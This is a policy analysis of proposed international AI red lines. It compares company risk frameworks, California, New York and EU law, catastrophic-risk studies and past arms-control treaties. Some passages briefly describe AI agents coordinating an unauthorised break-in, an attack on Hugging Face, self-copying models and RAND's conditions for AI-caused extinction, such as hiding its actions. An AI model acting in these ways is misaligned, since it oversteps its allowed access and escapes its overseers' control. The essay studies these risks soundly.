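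European law has since made OpenAI address manipulation again. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how it complies with the EU's code of practice and California's law. The framework lists harmful manipulation alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but sets risk tiers only for the other three, so there is no threshold for manipulation at which OpenAI must stop. OpenAI argues that monitoring people's use of a model after release works better against influence campaigns than testing the model beforehand.

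### How large a harm the law has in mind

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

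California's threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. Its figure of $1 billion in property damage is less than a hundredth of the "hundreds of billions" in the *Preparedness Framework*. The 2001 anthrax attacks, which had 22 victims, would still not meet California's threshold. The NotPetya cyberattack caused total losses of ten times California's figure, but much of that was lost revenue, which might not count as property damage.

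The words "single incident" also exclude large harms that build up from many small incidents. If AI increased worldwide cybercrime by $100 billion a year through millions of small thefts, no individual theft would come close to the threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* cites a comparison of Californian and European incident-reporting rules, which found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that are too small to report individually.

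New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses essentially the same definition as California's. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the threshold at 100 people instead of 50 and prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, the closest either state came to a capability ban on frontier models. Developers must instead publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

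The EU's AI Act covers "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It doesn't define these risks by a number of deaths. Developers of the most capable models can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks and decide in advance what level of risk they will accept.

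These laws make some company promises enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. This gives developers a reason to be careful about what they publish. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework*, not the *Preparedness Framework*, as its framework under California law. The tier tables in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of a Critical cyber model almost word for word but omit the instruction to halt further development. The document's general rule is that OpenAI will not deploy a model with too much remaining risk until it has added safeguards.

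### What the law forbids

The AI Act does contain outright bans, but on different matters. As adopted in 2024, it prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people by deceptive or subliminal means that cause significant harm
- exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty
- social scoring
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from their personality or profile
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
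- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting people by their biometric data to infer traits such as race or political opinions
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

All eight ban particular uses of AI, and a government could justify each by the wrong it does to an individual. The EU prohibits a school from using AI to read its pupils' emotions, but lets a developer release a model that could help make a biological weapon if the safeguards are good enough. The difference makes some sense, because officials can recognise an emotion-reading camera when they see one and little is lost by forbidding it, whereas a model skilled in biology may also help to develop vaccines.

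The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent scientists for governments, sorts dangers by cause into three groups: malicious use, where people use AI to do harm; malfunctions, where AI causes harm that nobody intended; and systemic risks, which arise from AI's widespread use. The scientists did not limit the report to dangers that someone might prohibit, so it also covers unemployment.

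The table compares the six areas of risk from the Global Call's workshops with the other classifications, and adds two more dangers. "Code" means the EU's code of practice, and "Act" means the bans in the AI Act.

| Danger | OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta, 2025 | EU | California and New York | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
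| CBRN uplift | Biological and chemical | Biological and chemical | Yes | Biological and chemical | Code | Yes | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement; the rest under study | Sabotage and automated research | Yes | – | Code | Yes | Malfunctions |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Code | If the AI acts without human oversight | Malicious use |
| Autonomous weapons | – | – | – | – | Military AI exempt | – | – |
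| Mass manipulation | Dropped in 2025 | – | Exploratory | – | Code; some uses banned in Act | – | Malicious use |
| Children's safety | – | – | – | – | Exploiting children's weaknesses banned in Act | – | Partly, under malicious use |
| Mass surveillance | – | – | – | – | Some forms banned in Act | – | No category of its own |
| Unemployment | – | – | – | – | – | – | Systemic risks |

The table gives campaigners good support for three of their six areas: CBRN uplift, loss of control and cyberattacks. People with very different interests, including companies that would lose money from a ban, agree that these dangers deserve special attention. But they did not reach this view independently. OpenAI borrowed from Meta's criteria and, according to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

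Support for the other three areas is weaker, but a dash doesn't mean the danger is small. Autonomous weapons are missing mainly because armies decide how to use them, and chatbot companies and laws on commercial AI have little influence over those decisions. Companies and legislators also protect children through other policies and laws, which don't depend on calling the harm catastrophic.

### Few binding rules, and fewer on capabilities

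Many other jurisdictions share the EU's preference for banning uses of AI. The study of twenty jurisdictions examined rules on general-purpose AI in places that are influential in AI governance but host no frontier developer. It covered four areas: duties to assess severe risks, testing of models, prohibitions, and reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty had rules in at least three of these areas by the end of July 2026.

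Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. The rest were in documents such as guidance, national strategies and draft legislation. Three quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI, and most of the definitions were in documents with little or no legal force. The prohibitions covered what people do with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. The researchers point out that enforcement then has to wait until somebody causes harm.

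Most of these governments have given the work to existing institutions. Four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so a bank regulator might supervise a bank's use of a model but have no authority over the model's developer. Governments have also created some new bodies to test models, but almost none of them can act on what they find.

The study bases its percentages on the number of provisions, so a strict European duty counts as much as a sentence in another country's strategy. It is a working paper, and one of its authors belongs to The Future Society, which helped to launch the Global Call. But its findings don't help the campaign, because they suggest that few governments have so far banned at home the dangerous capabilities that campaigners want them to ban by treaty. The sample also excludes the United States and China, where developers build most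 of the leading models and a capability ban would matter most.

The researchers argue that states can close many of these gaps before agreeing on which capabilities to prohibit. For example, they could require developers to have their models evaluated. This would give the negotiators of a later ban some evidence, whereas a treaty signed now would oblige many governments to enforce limits they cannot check.

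### Citing a company's threshold as a precedent

Supporters of red lines often cite company frameworks as proof that thresholds are feasible. Jackson and colleagues discuss the frameworks under the same heading as treaties that ban whole classes of weapons. But a treaty against biological weapons bans them however securely a state stores them, whereas reaching a capability threshold, in METR's summary, only calls for new safeguards.

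The frameworks show that companies take certain dangers seriously and can describe what a dangerous model would be able to do. They don't show that any company has agreed to give up such a model, settle who should judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, or stop a company from changing the threshold later. OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework*, for example, allowed the company to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI dropped that scale in 2025 and now asks whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.

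The consequences of crossing a threshold also affect how sure a company wants to be before it says a model has crossed. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would cost a developer $1 billion. If safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent the whole loss, the developer should add them whenever the probability of danger is above 1%. If crossing the threshold instead meant giving up $500 million in sales, the developer would want to be more than 50% sure before admitting that the model had crossed. OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold simply because it could not rule this out, which companies can do because the precaution costs them relatively little.

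The frameworks' wording is the most useful thing a treaty could borrow from them. Drafters could take OpenAI's definition of a Critical cyber model, let outside inspectors apply it, and remove any exception for companies with good safeguards or careless rivals. But a company that expected its definition to be used this way would probably have written a much narrower one.

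## How the AI categories compare with general accounts of global catastrophe

AI companies and legislators list only dangers that AI might cause. Researchers who study global catastrophe compare those dangers with asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and natural disease on a common scale of size and likelihood. This comparison also makes it easier to notice that a plague designed with AI's help could be classed as an AI catastrophe, a pandemic, or both.

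### How large a catastrophe has to be

Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković set the best-known threshold for a global catastrophe in their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They counted an event that kills 10 million people or does $10 trillion of damage, but not one that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage, and left the range in between vague. Bostrom later set the threshold for a devastated civilisation at the death of 15% of humanity, which today would be 1.2 billion people, or 120 times the earlier figure of 10 million.

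The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code, defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without giving a numerical threshold. It defines an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord uses "existential" more broadly, for anything that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as existential under his definition but not under the Act's.

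Governments use much lower thresholds when they plan for domestic emergencies. The top band for deaths in Britain's National Risk Register starts above 1,000, and some AI laws set their threshold at 50. A danger can therefore count as "catastrophic" in one document and fall short of another's threshold by a factor of 10,000.

The table places the six areas from the Global Call's workshops, plus nuclear command, on Bostrom and Ćirković's scale.

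| Danger | Claimed worst case | Harm so far | Could it reach 10 million deaths or $10 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Extinction through engineered disease | No known epidemic | Yes |
| Loss of control | Extinction | Break-ins at several organisations | Yes |
| AI in nuclear command | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones | None outside simulations | Yes |
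| Cyberattacks | Over $1 trillion from a long blackout | Break-ins without cascading failures | Probably not |
| Autonomous weapons | Massacres | Some use in war; AI's share of the deaths is unclear | Only with a rich state's money |
| Mass manipulation | Loss of self-government | Shifts of opinion that mostly fade | Not directly |
| Harm to children | Abuse and suicides | Sexual images, harmful chatbot conversations | No |

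Three of the seven AI categories could pass the threshold for global catastrophe, but none has come close so far. This doesn't refute the claims, since nobody alive has seen a supervolcano erupt either. However, geologists can find evidence of past eruptions in rock, and there is no comparable record for AI.

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, points out two problems with a threshold of this kind. Heart and circulatory disease kills more than 20 million people a year, yet nobody calls it a global catastrophe, so the threshold seems to assume a new and sudden event. It also counts only deaths and money, so it would miss a slow loss of stable government. The study therefore combines the threshold with broader measures such as the stability of institutions. Manipulation and surveillance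 can qualify as catastrophes only on measures like these.

### How catastrophes spread

Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024), in *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a reprint of a 2018 article, sort catastrophes by how they work instead of by what starts them. They break each one down into three parts:

- **A critical system fails.** These are systems that people need to survive in their current form. They range from physical conditions and the human body to ecosystems, food supply and health care.
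- **The failure spreads worldwide.** It can travel through nature, as dust does in the air, or through human networks such as air travel and the internet. Replicators, which make copies of themselves, spread fastest.
- **People fail to prevent or contain it.** The fault may lie with individuals, with relations between them, with institutions, or with cooperation beyond any one institution.

If people fail to deflect a large asteroid, for example, the impact spreads dust around the world and crops die for lack of sunlight.

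An engineered pandemic fits this scheme easily. The pathogen attacks the human body, and health care and food supply may break down if enough people fall ill. It is a replicator that air passengers can carry between countries. The failures might include a company selling synthetic DNA without checking its customers, and the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of an inspectorate.

Manipulation fits the scheme less well because it mainly makes other catastrophes more likely, rather than being one itself. Ideas that encourage people to share them are replicators too, and they could damage the institutions that govern a society. But the worst effect would be on the third part of the scheme, because a misled society is worse at preventing other disasters.

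In loss-of-control scenarios, the critical system is the hardest element to identify. A model that copies itself from server to server is a replicator, and the attack on Hugging Face is good evidence of institutional failure. But an escaped model that only earned cryptocurrency would not endanger humanity. To kill large numbers of people, it would have to harm their bodies or disrupt their food or power supply. Campaigners can reply that nobody can predict how a more intelligent opponent will win, which may be true but gives treaty drafters little help in deciding which systems to protect.

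Avin and colleagues designed the scheme partly to find measures that work against several dangers at once. Food that grows without sunlight would save lives after an asteroid impact, a supereruption or a nuclear war. By the same reasoning, a system for detecting new diseases is useful whether a pathogen came from an animal, a laboratory accident or a terrorist who used a chatbot, while a ban on AI addresses only the last. Avin and colleagues caution that a measure that covers more dangers isn't automatically better, since cost and effectiveness also matter.

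Their article also partly supports the campaigners. They argue that ordinary disaster response is inadequate when there is little time to react and no second chance, and their six examples of ways to reduce risk include restrictions on the spread of risky technologies.

### Ord's odds

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord estimated the chance that each danger would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Willis and colleagues reviewed many of the same dangers in 2024 but gave no overall probability for AI.

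| Danger | Ord's estimate | What Willis and colleagues report about likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Deeply uncertain |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Little evidence to judge by |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Estimates of a war this century range from negligible to over 80% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | One supereruption about every 15,000 years |
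| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | One large impact about every 10 million years |

The columns measure different things, because most nuclear wars or eruptions would not end humanity's prospects. For natural dangers, though, readers can use one column to check the other. Evidence supports a frequency of one supereruption every 15,000 years, or a 1 in 150 chance per century. Ord's figure therefore implies that about one in 67 supereruptions would be an existential catastrophe, a fraction that is open to dispute.

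Ord's 1 in 10 figure for AI combines two judgements. He has explained it as roughly a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future to it. The 50% reflects surveys of AI researchers, but the 20% is his own estimate, and replacing it with 1% would lower the total to 1 in 200.

Ord says that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. The risk from AI could then be as low as 1 in 30 and the risk from engineered pandemics as high as 1 in 10, which would reverse their order, but both would still be well above the risk from nuclear war. The skilled forecasters in the 2022 tournament were well outside that range. They put the risk of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, about a 26th of Ord's figure, although his also includes catastrophes that people survive.

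*Extinction of the human species* describes the odds only as the author's own assessment. Other critics object to assessing one hazard at a time, because a war could weaken defences against disease, or a famine could start a war. Ord's estimates already allow for the precautions he expects people to take, so a government can't use them to judge how dangerous AI would be without those precautions, or how much protection a ban would add.

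Ord's ranking is a reasonable argument for spending more effort on AI and engineered disease than on asteroids. It is weak support for any particular ban, because the two dangers it ranks highest also have the least evidence behind them.

### RAND's assessment and its sequel

The 2022 Act requires estimates of catastrophic risk over the next 30 years, including separate estimates for particular threats where these are "reasonably feasible and credible". Willis and colleagues decided that a separate estimate for AI did not meet this standard. They cite surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2019 and 2022, in which the median estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome were 5%, 2% and 5%, but they treat these figures as the researchers' beliefs rather than measurements of the risk.

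Their main finding is that AI differs in kind from the other five hazards they studied. Unlike an asteroid or a virus, which does physical damage, AI has no physical effect of its own. It makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". It might give a president a false warning of attack or help someone design a pathogen. A faulty system in the wrong place could also do damage without an attacker. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of an error in its new trading software.

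Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity within 30 years, and described such scenarios as thought exercises. The second part of this judgement is now out of date, because the incidents of 2026 included agents coordinating an unauthorised break-in. But these incidents don't show that a takeover is possible, and they don't answer Willis and colleagues' question about what a highly capable AI system would actually do to cause a global catastrophe.

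The assessment also lists pausing AI development until safety protocols exist as one way to make a catastrophe less likely, without recommending it. AI is the only one of the six hazards for which Willis and colleagues list no way to improve response and recovery, because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. This uncertainty makes prevention more important, but also makes it harder to say what a treaty should prevent.

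The Act requires a new report only every ten years, so the next is due in December 2033. Meanwhile another RAND team has taken up the question of what AI would have to do. Its leader, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and examined three means:

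- **Nuclear weapons.** Firing all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors.
- **Disease.** A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave over 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone, but the AI system would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Greenhouse gases.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

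The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary weapons or factories, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running once no people were left to maintain it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps by accident.

The four requirements are more useful than a percentage because a government could watch for each one or try to block it. MIRI's treaty drafters would dispute the first requirement, since they say people could also die as a side effect of whatever the system was doing. The team examined only known means, so it may have missed others.

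Vermeer rejects shutting down AI, which he says makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. But someone who values the benefits highly may still accept a delay if the risk is large enough. He instead proposes fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would reduce the danger whether or not AI was the cause.

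### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The academic literature on AI catastrophe has no standard list of categories either. Chin surveys more than a dozen classifications and finds the choice of categories fairly subjective. Two of these classifications are especially useful for identifying what the campaigns leave out.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. In the decisive kind, one overwhelming event ends human control or human life, as in most arguments for banning superintelligence. In the accumulative kind, many smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption gradually weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock it would once have survived.

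Suppose a society faces one severe shock every ten years and has a 99% chance of recovering from each. Over a century, it has about a 10% chance of failing to recover at least once. If AI's smaller harms reduced its chance of recovery from each shock to 95%, the chance of failing at least once would rise to about 40%, even if none of those harms was itself a catastrophe. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure a society's chance of recovery.

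Accumulative risk is the best reason for campaigners to put unemployment or disinformation on a list of catastrophes, but it only weakly supports a ban aimed at any one of them. If the danger comes from many harms together, governments can reduce it by limiting whichever are easiest to limit, and ordinary regulation does this better than a ban. Decisive risks suit a ban because a government that waits for the harm may have no later chance to act.

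### What the campaigns leave out

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside proposed four sources of catastrophic AI risk in 2023: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Organisational risks are accidents that happen because a company or laboratory is careless, badly run or too complicated for its staff to understand.

Malicious use and rogue AIs closely match headings on the campaigners' lists. Campaigners cite the AI race as a reason why companies won't stop by themselves. Their lists have no heading for organisational accidents, although the incidents of 2026 include many examples. Campaigners count the attack on Hugging Face as loss of control, which focuses attention on the model rather than the people who ran the test.

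The omission makes sense for a campaign that wants prohibitions, since states cannot ban mistakes. They can require companies to accept independent inspections, report incidents and let staff stop a test, and these rules might have prevented the July attack at lower cost than banning the model. But inspectors can have the wrong incentives too. Avin and colleagues recall that before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the same Japanese authorities supervised and promoted the nuclear industry. A government that wants to win the AI race would have a similar conflict of interest when inspecting its own companies.

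Slow failures of complex systems are also largely missing, apart from the Athens session's heading for AI in critical infrastructure. A bank, a power company and a hospital might each adopt AI for good reasons and come to depend on the same faulty model, without any single decision crossing a red line. Chin distinguishes these non-linear risks, in which small failures interact, from linear ones such as CBRN misuse, in which someone uses a capable model to cause harm directly. Prohibitions are much better suited to linear risks than to non-linear ones.

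### Counting the same danger twice

Lists of dangers often mix causes with outcomes. Common Dreams' *This is How the World Ends* (2015) reproduces a list of twelve global risks, with separate entries for pandemics, synthetic biology and AI. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) has separate chapters on biological and chemical warfare, pandemics and AI. If an army used AI to design a contagious weapon, the result would belong in all three chapters. Catalogues limited to AI have the same problem. Jackson and colleagues note that many entries overlap in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large collection of potential and observed AI risks.

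Overlap does no harm in a list that only tells officials whom to consult. It matters when someone adds up the entries. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of the next century, 50 of which contain a catastrophe:

| What happens | Number of futures | Counted under "pandemics" | Counted under "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People engineer a pandemic without AI | 20 | Yes | No |
| People engineer a pandemic with AI's help | 10 | Yes | Yes |
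| An AI system causes a pandemic by itself | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system causes a catastrophe by other means | 10 | No | Yes |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 30 |

Adding the counts under the two headings gives 70 catastrophes, 40% too many. Ord partly avoids this problem by limiting his AI entry to unaligned systems, so a pandemic that a terrorist engineers with a chatbot's help counts under engineered pandemics. Campaigners could do the same by counting each case under either CBRN uplift or loss of control. They don't publish totals, but a long list can still give the impression of many independent reasons for a ban when several entries describe the same event.

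The overlap also affects how many catastrophes a ban would prevent. In the example, a perfectly effective ban on dangerous AI would prevent 30 if states did nothing else. If better defences against disease already stopped half of all engineered pandemics, the same ban would prevent only 20 more. The defences would also stop 10 pandemics unrelated to AI, which no AI treaty could do.

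## What earlier binding bans rested on, and how governments answer the AI case

A ban will not work if key states refuse to sign it, or sign it and cheat. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* answers this concern by arguing that humanity has "consistently come together" to make binding rules when inaction would be catastrophic. It cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, landmines and the ozone layer. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons also cite a 1995 protocol against blinding lasers.

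"Consistently" is too strong, because the organisers mention only agreements that states managed to reach. At The Hague in 1899, states promised not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When the promise came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft looked more useful and several major powers declined, and in the First World War they bombed each other's cities.

### Six treaties and how well they held

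| Treaty and year of agreement | Harm that justified it | Had it happened? | What members gave up | Who checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear war between a growing number of nuclear powers | Two cities destroyed in 1945, no nuclear war since | Nuclear weapons, except for five states | International inspectors | Nine states have the weapons today |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Deliberate disease | Yes, in Japanese attacks on China | Developing, making and keeping the weapons | Nobody | The Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale |
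| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Skin cancer and other damage from a thinner ozone layer | The layer was thinning; most of the illness lay ahead | CFCs and similar gases, in stages | Members' reports and measurements of the air | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Gas attacks on soldiers and civilians | Yes, many times | Developing, making, keeping and using the weapons | International inspectors | Members destroyed all declared stocks; Syria used gas after joining |
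| Blinding-laser protocol, 1995 | Soldiers blinded in large numbers | No | Lasers designed to blind permanently | Nobody | No confirmed use in war |
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Civilians killed and maimed, often years after a war | Yes, thousands every year | Anti-personnel mines | Members' own reports; campaigners monitor them | Over 50 million mines destroyed; five members left in 2025–26 |

The nuclear treaty has done better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The treaty isn't the only reason for its success, since many countries also relied on American or Soviet protection. In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, countries got help with civilian nuclear power and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)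 account for the nuclear material that members declare. Iraq secretly worked on a bomb while it was a member, and the full extent of its work became clear only after it lost a war in 1991. The agency then obtained wider inspection rights, but only in countries that accept them.

The Soviet biological programme shows how a state can violate a ban that has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the 1972 convention and then expanded its work on biological weapons, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments were suspicious but could not prove a violation. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin,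 admitted it in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected. A secret AI project could be at least as hard to find, because its building would look like any other data centre.

The chemical convention has inspectors, and the Global Call's organisers point out that these inspectors have overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. That total covers only what members declared. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but international investigators found that its forces used chlorine and sarin in later attacks. Members may demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

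The blinding-laser protocol is the best precedent for acting before the harm occurs, but it is very narrow. States gave up only laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Their armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, even though those lasers can also damage eyes.

The Mine Ban Treaty was the quickest of these bans. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate in October 1996, and they signed 14 months later, without the United States, Russia or China. The Global Call's organisers cite it as proof that middle powers can make binding law when the largest military powers stay away. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, have since left because they decided after its invasion of Ukraine that they might need mines. Their withdrawal shows that a ban based on a weapon's low military value can weaken when that value rises.

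The Montreal Protocol has the best record of the six, though it began in 1987 as an agreement only to halve the use of CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in the 1990s, when the evidence was stronger and substitutes were available. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, came to support controls, partly because it could sell the substitutes. Members also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. After 2012, factories in eastern China apparently resumed making one of the banned gases. Scientists detected it in the air, and emissions fell again after the violation became public.

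### A cloning treaty that became a declaration

The organisers also cite the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005, which they say established a crucial global norm. The declaration is not binding, though it may have established such a norm. France and Germany had proposed a treaty against cloning babies in 2001, and hardly any government wanted to defend it. But the United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for research, which Britain and several other countries allowed. After more than three years of argument, the General Assembly settled for a declaration against all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. It passed by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, and Britain continued to allow the research.

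States failed to write down a prohibition that nearly all of them supported, because some tied it to another that many opposed. An AI treaty could fail the same way if its drafters combined a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons with limits on frontier models.

### What helped, and which AI dangers have it

Four advantages seem to have made these bans easier to agree on and keep. Governments agreed that the outcome was bad, even if it had not happened yet. They could identify the banned object. They could do without it, because it had little military value or because they had a substitute. And the main producers supported the ban, or at least didn't fight it. The Montreal Protocol had all four advantages. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments could not reliably identify the banned object, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons. The United States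 had given up biological weapons in 1969, but the Soviet leadership saw more value in them.

Six treaties are too few to prove which advantage matters most, but they allow a rough comparison with the AI categories.

| AI danger | Agreed harm | Identifiable object | Easy to give up | Support from main producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | Yes | Hard, since the same model helps medicine | Open release perhaps, the models no | For safeguards, not for a ban |
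| Cyberattacks | Partly | Hard, since the same skill finds and fixes flaws | No | No |
| Autonomous weapons that target people | Disputed | Partly, since the software decides | No | The United States, Russia and Israel oppose a binding text |
| AI launching nuclear weapons | Yes | Not from outside | Yes, a person can decide | Political pledges by most nuclear powers |
| Mass manipulation | Disputed | No agreed test | No | Divided |
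| AI-generated sexual images of children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Unauthorised self-copying | Widely | Partly, by watching for large transfers | Yes | Untested |
| Superintelligence | Disputed | Only through substitutes such as chips | No | No |

A ban on AI-generated sexual images of children most resembles the CFC ban, but few people would call such images a global catastrophe. A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons has most of the same advantages, but nobody can check compliance, as with the biological convention. The case for banning self-copying AI is also fairly strong by this comparison, though no government has yet had to say what it would give up. The case for banning superintelligence is the weakest, because the technology's supporters expect enormous economic and military benefits and nobody sells a substitute, although campaigners hope that specialised AI could provide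 many of the same benefits.

### Where software breaks the analogy

The Global Call's organisers suggest a verification body modelled on the IAEA, with common auditing methods, and think the existing network of national AI safety institutes could help. The IAEA can do its job partly because physics sets a stable minimum for the material a bomb needs. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly what a country needs for a first bomb, and that figure won't fall much. The computation needed for a given AI ability, however, may fall to a third each year. If the plutonium requirement fell that fast, a bomb that takes 8 kilograms today would take about 300 grams in three years, and inspectors would have to detect ever smaller amounts.

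Destroying a model is also harder to verify than destroying a weapon. Inspectors can weigh nerve gas and watch it burn in a furnace, but a government that deletes a model in front of them may have another copy on a disk, which air sampling would not detect. Large groups of chips are easier to find because they need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. A ban on big training runs would therefore be more like the nuclear treaty than a ban on possessing a particular model would be.

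General-purpose models may also be hard to replace with safer substitutes. A refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold, but a model's ability to plan a chemical synthesis for a drug company is largely the same ability that a poisoner would want, so a developer may be unable to remove one and keep the other. The chemical convention's tests of purpose and quantity are little help, because millions of strangers use one model and anyone can copy the file.

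Governments know how to pass treaty duties on to firms, so the fact that private companies build most AI is a weaker objection to a binding ban than it seems. Private companies also made CFCs, and inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial factories.

The landmine ban is a useful precedent for only some AI bans. A country that gives up mines protects its own farmers even if its neighbours refuse, so a treaty with about 160 members achieves much of what a universal one would. A ban on superintelligence would hardly reduce the danger if 190 countries adopted it but the two leading countries carried on. A ban on AI that poses as a human is more like the mine ban, since each country can enforce it in its own market.

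A definition agreed at the first meeting of AI treaty talks could also be out of date by the signing. If the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow eightfold during even the 14 months that the landmine negotiators needed. The best model for dealing with this is the Montreal Protocol, whose members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for a gas they already control. The change binds every member without new ratification. An AI treaty could let its members adjust technical thresholds in the same way, though a great power might refuse to join a treaty in which others could outvote it.

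### Washington and Beijing

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). President Trump told the Assembly that his country would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, as Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports. He promised to watch AI closely but to "encourage it, not rein it in". The next day, at the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

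The American objection is partly about who would write the rules. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a panel of 40 scientists and a Global Dialogue on AI governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). When the Assembly appointed the scientists the following February, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Shorouk's *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* (2026) reports that the American delegate called the panel a considerable overreach of the UN's mandate. She said her country would not hand authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had been opaque.

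The worry about authoritarian influence is reasonable for a body with power over laboratories, but much less so for a panel that writes reports. It is also compatible with supporting some binding bans. In 2025 Trump told the same Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance. His government objects to international control of a technology in which the United States leads, but supports enforcing a ban on weapons the country gave up long ago.

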